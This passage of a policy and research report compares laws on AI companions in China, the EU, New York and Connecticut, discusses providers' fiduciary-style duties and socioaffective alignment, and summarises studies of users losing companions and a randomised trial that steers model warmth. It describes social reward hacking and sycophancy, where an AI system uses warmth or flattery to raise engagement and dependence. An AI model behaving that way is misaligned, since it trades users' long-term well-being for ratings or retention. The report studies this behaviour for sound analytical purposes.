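For adults, the changes mostly reduce what providers must do. Singer and Sheehan had expected the training-data rule to soften, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train on user conversations. They also reported a scholar's warning that the human takeover could make a crisis worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private. For minors, the changes are stricter in some ways and looser in others. A 15-year-old can no longer have a virtual girlfriend, but can apparently use a companion cast as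 a friend without a parent's consent.

Technical standards may determine how far the Measures reach. While the rules were in draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed that a dialogue should count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". An ordinary assistant that notices a user is upset and softens its answer would meet two. Under the final text, a regulator would still have to decide whether that interaction was sustained.

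In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticize the Measures for leaving core concepts unclear, failing to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, and using too crude a standard for deciding who is vulnerable. They would add mental condition as a factor. The Measures give special protections to minors and older people, so a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the general ones.

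Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or refusal to comply, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small, and a large company would have more to fear from the regulators' power to order it to stop the service.

### The EU KIDS Act proposal

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law might apply. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Digital Services Act already obliges most online platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their safety. But lawmakers wrote that duty with platforms in mind.

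Members of the European Parliament had asked for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The Commission's KIDS Act proposal of 17 September 2026 sets a minimum age for social media but bases its approach to chatbots on their design.

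Article 14(1)(a) covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Their providers must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the aim more broadly in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14(1)(a) seems to allow a friendly chatbot as long as its friendliness is unlikely to create emotional dependence.

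Both halves of the test are hard to apply. Roeingh points out that a bot can simulate a relationship without calling itself a friend, because consistently empathic and agreeable replies can feel relational. Training can produce such replies, and Article 14 does not expressly deal with training. The phrase "system behaviours" may partly fill that gap, since it covers what the chatbot does, whatever the cause. Likelihood is harder to assess, because a provider has to predict it before launch for users as different as a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

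Other parts of the proposal are easier to check. Social networks, video platforms and games that embed a chatbot must not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they must make it easy to opt out. The proposal also restricts memory and requires risk assessments.

None of this is binding yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, still have to negotiate the law and may change Article 14. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* gives 26 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments, which the Commission will summarise for both institutions.

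### New York's twelve restricted features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), operators may not give minors a chatbot with "unsafe AI companion features", meaning features that do any of the following:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions
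- state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority
- present replies as the chatbot's own opinions, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions without a prompt
- reuse personal or health information from earlier sessions or from more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
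- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and appropriate adults
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material.

S9051B covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, not just companion apps. New York's earlier companion law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research. S9051B exempts those systems only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it appears to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

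The statute refers to features but defines nearly all of them by their outputs, so much of it can be enforced one message at a time. An ordinary moderation filter lets "I missed you" pass, but an operator could train a classifier to flag it as simulated emotion. This makes enforcement simpler, but the rule also covers harmless talk. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" now counts as illegal flattery. An earlier draft restricted flattery only where it took priority over the user's safety, but the final text dropped that condition. The rule against posing as a real or fictional human also seems to prohibit a history tutor from speaking to a class as Abraham Lincoln.

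Operators may provide the restricted features to a user, even an adult, only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a "covered minor". The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't depend on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must delete the information collected for an age check right after attempting it, unless another law requires them to keep it.

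The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, surrender of profits and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored it, argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Raine's case directly supports the rule on suicide content. The rules on flattery and opinions need the further argument that a bot can more easily lead a child into harm if the child sees it as a friend.

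### Connecticut's capability test, and Congress

Connecticut enacted SB5 on 27 May 2026, and its companion rules take effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a provider may not offer minors an AI companion that the provider could reasonably foresee is "capable of" any of eight kinds of conduct. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in romantic or sexual interaction, discouraging the child from seeking help from an appropriate adult, and rewarding the child at unpredictable intervals to maximise time spent. The companion also may not prioritise validating the user's beliefs or wishes over factual accuracy or the user's safety. New York dropped a similar condition on flattery.

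The word "capable" makes the test severe. If a companion encourages disordered eating in one of every 100,000 conversations with minors, the provider should expect about ten cases in a million such conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of no cases is about 1 in 22,000. Almost any language model is capable of almost anything at some rate, and after launch the provider can foresee it. DLA Piper concludes that the law may work as a ban on providing chatbots to minors, especially because its definition seems to cover every general-purpose chatbot open to consumers. A court could soften the standard by asking what careful testing would have revealed, but companies cannot count on that. They do have a safe harbour if they reasonably determined that the user was an adult.

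Published summaries of the law disagree on some points. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* includes "fostering inappropriate emotional dependence" among the conduct that operators must prevent, but the list that DLA Piper quoted before the governor signed the bill does not. DLA Piper also wrote that users and parents could sue, whereas Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* says the law creates no private right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

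No federal statute places comparable limits on companions. In late October 2026, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that Congress was "doing little to regulate AI" and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either. Several bills are pending. In July, two House Democrats proposed that developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). In the Senate, the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits.

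### Three messages under four sets of rules

Three messages from the ten-year-old's case show how each text distinguishes attachment from dependence: the unprompted question about lunch, the notification after two days away, and the promise to always be there. The table assumes that the provider knows her age and that all four sets of rules apply as currently written.

| Rules | "Was lunch any better today?" | "I missed you" | "I'll always be here. Come back whenever you feel misunderstood." |
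|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Allowed alone, but possible evidence of an aim to induce dependence | The same, and a breach if it holds her after she asks to quit |
| KIDS Act, Article 14(1)(a) | Probably allowed | Uncertain | Barred if the design is likely to create dependence |
| New York's S9051B | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Connecticut's SB5, in DLA Piper's summary | Allowed | Allowed, unless part of an unpredictable reward schedule | Allowed, unless it discourages her from seeking adult help |

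New York bars the question about lunch because it reuses something personal from an earlier session, and probably also because it brings up her feelings unprompted. The other two messages claim an emotion or imply a relationship. The results in Connecticut depend on which summary of the law is right. If the law does cover "inappropriate emotional dependence", the promise to always be there becomes much riskier.

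In the happier version of her story, the girl receives the same early messages, then joins a choir and opens the app only now and then. New York would treat both versions alike, because its law doesn't depend on what happened to the child. China's Article 8 would distinguish between them, since only one involves damage to her relationships, but a regulator may therefore have no case until that damage has occurred.

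The KIDS Act would have the provider decide in advance whether a design is likely to make children dependent, but "likely" can be read in two ways. Suppose a design comforts nine children in ten and leaves the tenth dependent. Dependence is unlikely for any one child, but the provider should expect 10,000 cases among 100,000 children. The wording of Article 14(1)(a) fits either reading, so a provider could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The second reading makes more sense for a mass-market product, because the provider designs for the whole group, but lawmakers would then have to say how many cases are too many.

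If the user were a lonely man of 40, only the Chinese rules on dependence would apply to him.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that such rules are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a strict reader could treat the polite phrase "I'm sorry to hear that" as a claim to human emotion. DLA Piper says Connecticut's rule on validation may bring First Amendment challenges and accusations of political bias, because enforcing it may require the state to decide which of a user's beliefs are factually accurate.

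Supporters can reply that regulators will fill in the details. New York's attorney general may issue rules, China has its standards committee, and Colorado's draft already translates simulated dependence into behaviours that a tester can look for. This answers only part of the complaint, because dependence is hard to define and a rule about it stays vague. A rule about particular outputs is more precise but also catches some harmless messages. Colorado's question about whether a companion uses loneliness or guilt to keep a child talking seems a better compromise than New York's ban on flattery, because it describes a kind of pressure that a tester can still recognise in a transcript.

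The rules also burden adults. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier version of the bill would impose age verification on every user despite its "actual knowledge" standard, and the final law has the same structure. An adult who refuses the check gets the version meant for children. Sidley expects Connecticut's rules to lead to age checks or significant redesigns of many general models, in which case adults could lose features that the law still allows them. In China, adults must register and give details such as their age and an emergency contact, whom the provider must call in a life-threatening crisis. Defenders of the rules can reply that deletion rules and alternatives to ID limit the intrusion, and that adults who pass the check keep the companions they want.

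American lawmakers are inconsistent in limiting these protections to minors. If users can't see dependence coming, that is true of many adults too, and JCOTS, the Virginia commission, found documented emotional and relational harm in both adults and minors, though scientific evidence on minors was limited. The usual justification for stopping at 18 is that adults may make their own mistakes, which concedes a good deal to the defenders of user choice. China avoids the inconsistency, but in a way that critics elsewhere would reject. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content contrary to "core socialist values", so providers have to police intimate conversations for politics as well as for harm.

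The most sympathetic objection is that these rules take support from people who have little of it. Roeingh acknowledges that comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a companion useful. The Business Council adds that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose most if companies withdrew their products. Writing about a British plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, McStay (2026) notes in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. A ban on virtual partners, in Britain or China, therefore misses most of the relationships young people form with AI, while a rule broad enough to cover those relationships would also cover the help young people get from them.

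Supporters answer that a chatbot can comfort users without simulating a bond. New York's rule on emotional content still lets a chatbot respond directly when a child brings up her feelings, the KIDS Act proposal does not ban emotional engagement, and China's Measures encourage companionship services for older people. A chatbot could tell the girl that eating alone sounds hard and suggest that she talk to her mother or a teacher. For a child with a kind mother, that may well be better than a companion that says it misses her. A child with no adult to turn to could lose more, especially if the chatbot is not allowed to ask the next day how things went.

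Few people on either side defend companions that use guilt, secrecy or pleas to stay. Even ITIF, which opposes broad restrictions, objects to companions that act hurt when a user stays away. The two sides still disagree about warmth that puts no pressure on the user, such as a friendly question about lunch. The case for banning such warmth depends on evidence that it leads to dependence by itself.

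## The view that providers owe continuing care to attached users

A ban on cultivating dependence does little for someone who is already attached. Suppose a lonely man of 40 has talked to the same companion every evening for two years. If the provider replaces the model tonight, the companion may have the same name and memories tomorrow but a different manner. Neither a notice that he is talking to an AI nor a rule about unpredictable rewards gives him a claim against the company. The third view holds that he has one because the provider, by inviting him to rely on the companion, took on duties that last as long as the relationship and cover how it ends.

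The view draws on the duties of loyalty that trustees and doctors owe, and on socioaffective alignment, a proposal from AI alignment research. These two sources support mostly the same practical duties, but they can conflict over whether a provider may change a companion for the user's own good.

### How inviting reliance creates a duty

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Lange (2026) compares companion providers to a firm whose financial adviser wins a client's trust over many months, as she tells him about her fears, her ambitions and her family. Lange argues that the adviser cannot then say he never promised her anything. If the firm wrote the scripts and follow-up routines that won her trust, it owes her something too, because it designed her reliance, expected it and profited from it. A contract clause denying any special relationship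 does not cancel the duty, since her expectations came from how the firm treated her. For companion providers, the equivalents of the scripts are memory, warmth and gradual self-disclosure.

Users know that a companion is software, but Lange argues that they can still expect commitment because the design produces that expectation. He adds that companions lack a protection found in even slight human relationships. A café manager can set a barista's hours and uniform but cannot rewrite how she talks to a regular customer. Parents who dislike a nanny's temperament have to hire another nanny. A provider, however, can rewrite a companion's whole manner overnight while the chat continues, and the user cannot take it up with the companion because it did not make the change. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". He thinks a provider wrongs users if it invites the expectations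 of a personal relationship while keeping this power, even if it never uses it. He allows that other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

The argument does not apply to novelists, who have the same power over their characters, because a novel does not build a two-way relationship with its reader. It also does not apply to a companion that a user runs and controls on his own computer. It applies partly to general assistants. Lange says that a provider that foresees people using its assistant as a companion, and lets them, must either design the assistant to disengage or accept the duties that follow.

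The adviser case gives good support to the claim that small print does not remove a duty. It is less helpful on what the duty requires, because an advisory firm can provide sound financial advice, but a companion provider may be unable to provide lasting devotion. Lange responds that a provider should either meet the expectations it creates or stop creating them.

### Loyalty and the other fiduciary duties

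A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a physician. Patients are vulnerable because they lack the doctor's expertise, so the law requires doctors to be loyal and penalises breaches. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how lawyers make loyalty workable by combining a general duty to serve the person's best interests with specific rules for each setting.

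Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary duties to assistants and companions that people use over long periods. A fiduciary must have power over another person and must also undertake to act in that person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that providers give this undertaking by designing a companion that seems attentive, constant and concerned. The undertaking is stronger when a system is built for support, invites personal disclosure and is meant for long-term use. Lange's argument also covers a general assistant that someone has used for months and given a lot of personal context.

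Lange derives four duties. The examples in the last column adapt his reasoning to companions.

| Duty | What it asks of the provider | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put users' interests ahead of engagement | Retention targets decide how warmly the companion replies |
| Care | Look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice | The provider could detect growing dependence but never checks |
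| Candour | Promise only what it can sustain, and announce important changes with reasons | The companion promises to be there forever, though the company has made no such commitment |
| Good faith | Change the companion only for purposes that fit the relationship users entered | The provider makes the companion distant because it thinks users ought to prefer that |

A breach of duty does not have to hurt anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds. Under California's SB 243, by contrast, a user can sue only after an actual injury.

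The duty of loyalty would probably change companies the most. Lange would let them make a profit and train on feedback that tracks real benefit to users, but he objects to letting retention or revenue measures shape the companion. He thinks a provider must eliminate this conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the companion's behaviour, and by letting outsiders review the training. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange suspects that neutralising the conflict will be hard, because systems are often optimised partly for engagement.

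Legal scholars have argued over a broader proposal to treat all digital platforms as fiduciaries. Lange cites Khan and Pozen's objections that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that enforcement at such a scale is difficult, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. He responds by limiting his account to long relationships and offering it as a complement to regulation. This answers the last objection better than the first, because he also finds the conflict deeply embedded in commercial assistants. The duties he proposes are standards for how companies organise themselves, which leaves open whether a court would enforce any of them.

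### Socioaffective alignment

The view's other root is a problem in training AI systems. Developers usually treat people's goals as fixed and use their feedback to judge how well a system meets them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that a long relationship can change both the goals and the feedback. Suppose a man starts using a companion in January because he wants the confidence to meet people. By June he would rather stay in and talk to it, and he gives it top ratings. Judged by those ratings, the system is doing well, even though it is failing to meet the goal he had in January.

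Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a user's goals while accounting for how the user and system influence each other. Kirk and colleagues call the opposite "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to win approval can produce flattery.

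Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need:

- Competence: should the system satisfy what the user wants now, or challenge him when that would help him later?
- Autonomy: how can his choices remain his own when the system keeps shaping his preferences?
- Relatedness: how should the comfort of a companion be weighed against the need for human company?

They do not claim to resolve these. They want oversight tools that flag problems early and help users notice patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them".

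That standard is hard to apply because the relationship also shapes the user's reflection. Judging by the man's views in January would count every change of mind against the companion, including good ones, while judging by his views in June would approve almost any change. A fairer test might be to ask him after he has learned how the provider tuned the companion and has spent some weeks away from it, but few users would agree to the break.

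The two roots can diverge here. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes users will be better off. The developer expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and explains why. Lange grants that this is loyal and candid but still finds a breach of good faith, because users never agreed to let the company change the assistant to fit its own idea of what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues are more open to built-in friction that keeps people's abilities from weakening, though they favour persuasion toward better habits where the user seeks it. Letting users choose between the old manner and the new one would satisfy both in most cases, but it would not help the man who in June prefers the version that keeps him at home.

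### What the duties would look like

A provider that accepted this view would:

- be honest that the companion is an AI and about what the company can sustain
- keep retention targets out of decisions about the companion's behaviour
- support the user's relationships with other people
- give notice before changing the model, personality, memory or safeguards, with reasons users can understand
- let users export their history and, where possible, move it to another service
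- provide a transition period and a clear ending when the relationship has to stop.

These duties allow more warmth than New York's new law does. The companion could ask the ten-year-old whether lunch was any better, as long as the company had not designed the question to bring her back. It could not promise her it would always be there, because no company can keep that promise.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their models should do

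OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on an update that added a section, "Respect real-world ties". The section is about keeping people connected to the wider world and avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on site that does users no good. This commitment is close to Lange's duty of loyalty, although OpenAI itself would decide which time on site benefits users.

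In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". She ruled out giving it a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence.

OpenAI has also changed its testing. Vecchione and colleagues report that the company said it had not treated excessive validation as a reason to block the launch of its April 2025 update. Later that year, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. This is an improvement, but the tests protect users only if a bad result can delay a release.

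Anthropic's equivalent document is Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its model, Claude. In it, helpfulness means caring about people's "deep interests" rather than pleasing them. The document also warns against training Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this does not serve the person, because such a rule might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This warning is relevant to the duty to support other relationships, since a companion that responds to every confidence by asking whether the user has told a friend could leave a lonely user feeling dismissed. On candour, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI character.

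Anthropic also says in a research post that it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit emotions for engagement or revenue, whether through their training or their makers' business incentives. The post describes Claude as "not designed for emotional support and connection". Lange cites it as evidence that providers know people use their systems for these purposes, and he argues that a provider that foresees and permits this use takes on duties.

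Both companies wrote these standards themselves and can revise them. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. The passages above also mainly concern what a model does in conversation, so a developer could still retire a model that followed all of them.

### How users understand the loss of a companion

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, gives the fullest account of what users go through at that point. The researchers gathered posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika users, and kept the 307,717 that still had text. A language model picked out 86,551 posts about "discontinuation", meaning any event that seriously disrupts a user's connection to a companion, whether caused by the provider, the user or an outside event such as a lost phone. The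 researchers closely read about 800 of these, stopping when two rounds in a row added nothing new.

The paper's introduction puts the number of posts about endings at more than 80,000, which is probably too high. When the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, they found 50 about discontinuation. At that rate, the full set would contain about 31,000 such posts. The lower estimate does not undermine the close reading, which was meant to find out what kinds of experience people have rather than how common each one is.

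Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that produced it. They wrote about moving a companion to another service, or about one being "trapped behind the Safety Layer". One user could therefore see an update as a glitch while another saw it as a death. Reactions varied with how human the companion seemed, whom the user held responsible and whether the user thought the change could be undone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found seven common patterns in these reactions.

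| What the user believes happened | Emotion | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| The company damaged or trapped the companion | Intense | Yes |
| The companion died when the model changed | Intense | No |
| The service has a temporary fault | Moderate | Yes |
| The company forced the companion to break up with the user | Intense | Yes |
| The companion chose to leave | Moderate to intense | Unclear |
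| The user ended a close relationship | Intense | Unclear |
| The user stopped using a service | Mild | Unclear |

Hoping to get the companion back could make the loss worse. Users who thought they could restore it often tried one repair after another. One kept archives of conversations and letters, loaded them into the system and waited for the moment when "she will glitch, and die again", a pattern the user called an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the difference using ambiguous loss, a loss that the bereaved can neither confirm nor rule out.

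Users who ended the relationship themselves showed the most closure. One had realised through the companion that they were transgender, came out in daily life and then said goodbye to the companion. The researchers conclude that users should have more control over endings. This is plausible, but people who choose to leave may already be more ready to let go, so their experience does not prove that having a choice would comfort someone whose provider is closing the app.

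The team then drew mock-up screens for a companion shaped like a cloud, something that people expect to form and disperse. The screens illustrate four designs:

- **Closure.** When the user shows progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship. The companion can also propose an ending, and a shared ritual marks it.
- **Restoration.** After the ending, the app reviews what the user learned and points to new activities, leaving room both to grieve and to rebuild.
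- **Practice.** Role-play becomes a labelled rehearsal for a real situation, such as approaching a classmate at lunch, with an exit button always in view.
- **Relatedness.** The app encourages the user to contact someone they know and helps them write the message.

The researchers also advise companies to put grief specialists on product teams and to assess an update's psychological impact before releasing it. Companies could run old and new models side by side for a while, have the companion mention the coming change, and let users export records in open formats. The researchers found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending to the relationship.

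The designs are still untested on users, and they draw on Western theories of grief and mostly English-language posts. The advice may also conflict with itself, because an export that lets a user keep a record of something that mattered also supplies material for another attempt to bring the companion back. A provider could reduce this risk by stating plainly that the old model is gone and that a copy elsewhere may behave differently.

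### Legal duties when a service closes

China's Interim Measures already require some of this care. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, Article 20 requires providers to tell users before closing a service, or to publish a notice promptly if advance warning is impossible. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history. Providers also remain responsible for safety while upgrading or terminating a service, and must carry out a new safety assessment when new technology significantly changes it.

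A duty that applies only when a service closes does not cover many disruptions. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed sexual role-play from the app, and users described their companions as "cold" afterward. The service stayed open, so a closure rule like Article 20 would not have required a warning. Such a rule would apply to a case like the Soulmate app, which shut down later that year and whose users held digital funerals. Even then, users would get notice and a copy of their chats, which is less than the transition period and help with moving that Lange proposes.

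Colorado's draft rules on model updates focus on whether safeguards for minors still work afterward. This protects a child from a companion that has become less safe, but does not prepare her for one that suddenly seems unfamiliar.

### Transition instead of preservation

Critics can argue that a duty of continuity would deepen the attachment it is meant to manage, because users have more reason to invest in a companion that the law protects. Requiring providers to tell users early on that the companion may change or end is supposed to counter this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this disclosure may also make users less likely to blame a change on ill will by the company. But there is only weak evidence that reminding users they are talking to an AI works, which is a reason not to expect the disclosure to prevent attachment.

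A more serious worry is that the duty could protect a harmful model. A strict duty to preserve whatever users were used to could have delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. Kirk and colleagues see a related danger in attachment itself. AI safety researchers want people to be able to correct or shut down a system without resistance, and users' grief can make this harder even if the system doesn't resist.

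Lange therefore asks for "the disclosure of material change, not its prevention". Providers may make changes to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and third parties, as long as safety is the real reason. The duty of care he describes also requires them to act when monitoring reveals a pattern of harm. The case is harder when a provider only suspects that an old model adults love is making some of them dependent. Withdrawing the model counts as care if the provider has good evidence, but otherwise the provider may be imposing its own view of how people should live. Lange would have independent reviewers examine such judgements, but he does not say how much evidence is enough.

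Evidence of slow harms has to come from users' private conversations, and Lange admits that the duty to look for it gives companies more power to watch people. He accepts privacy protections that limit what a provider can see, unless the provider chose them to avoid learning about harm. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a provider wanted to protect privacy or avoid that knowledge, so his proposal relies on companies documenting their reasons.

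The objection about running old systems forever is easier to answer, because Lange says explicitly that providers need not sustain a relationship indefinitely. A company that released two models a year and kept them all would be running ten after five years, each needing maintenance and safety work. Providers instead owe notice, portable records and help with the transition, which are temporary costs. A company that runs out of money may be unable to pay even for those, so it makes sense to require a working export function from the start.

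Transition also assumes that the user has other people to turn to. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some people turn to companions because of stigma or isolation, and that human company may not be available to them. A month's notice and an archive would spare the man of 40 the shock of finding his companion changed one evening. He would still lose his only company, and since he has no friends, helping him move to a similar companion might serve him better than prompting him to write to one.

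## Does relationship-seeking behaviour cause dependence or harm?

A man who talks to an AI companion every evening may be lonely because of it, or he may have started because he was lonely. He would look much the same to an observer either way. A trial can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold system. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran such a trial in 2025, and it provides the most direct evidence so far on whether warmth itself makes people dependent.

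### How the trial set the dose of warmth

The researchers needed a model whose relationship-seeking behaviour they could turn up or down in small steps. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. From these they trained one more list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely. The model carries on its calculation from

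*h* + λ*v*

instead of from *h*, where *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the vector and λ for the dose. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as its developer released it.

Steering a model to be warm is more complicated than giving it a written instruction, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

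The vector increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the dose increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth in the trial may therefore be due to flattery, which New York's law lists as a separate feature.

The main study enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one dose and one kind of topic, either personal and emotional matters or debates about UK policy. Half also had a model with memory of earlier sessions, which made little difference to most outcomes. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 1,820 reached the last one. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.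 The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons of a month's use with a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons of warm and cold models.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker can enjoy cigarettes less every year but crave them just as much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each session how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

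The table gives the average difference between people with warm models (doses of 0.5 and 1) and people with cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| *On scales from 0 to 100* | |
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance on it | +2.71 |
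| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| *In standard deviations* | |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

Warmth in AI models causes at least mild attachment. People assigned warm models were sadder when the week's conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship afterwards. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by their being needier to begin with.

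Liking and wanting also diverged over the month. In the first session, warm models were 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen 62%, to 4 points. About half of that fall came from people finding warm models less engaging, and half from people finding cold ones more engaging. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with warmer models, even as people felt less and less understood.

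The rise in distress is weaker evidence of a growing craving than it seems, because most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. Sadness that the conversations were finished could then be a response to the actual loss rather than a sign of craving. This problem doesn't affect the six-point gap between warm and cold models, because both groups faced the same ending.

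Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5. They were lower at 1, where Kirk and colleagues suspect that claims of lived experience and displays of emotion began to put people off. The typical model released in 2025 sits at about 0.3 on the same scale, not far from the peak. A company that tuned a model only for good ratings would end up close to the dose that produces the most attachment, even if it never considered attachment. Ratings from single sessions would also exaggerate how much people will enjoy that warmth a month later.

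Kirk and colleagues included one measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, participants could leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Averaged over the doses, though, people with warm models were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

### No measurable gain in well-being

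A month of warm conversations produced no detectable improvement in people's emotional or social health. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. Warm models lifted people's mood more during a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the lift shrank over the weeks.

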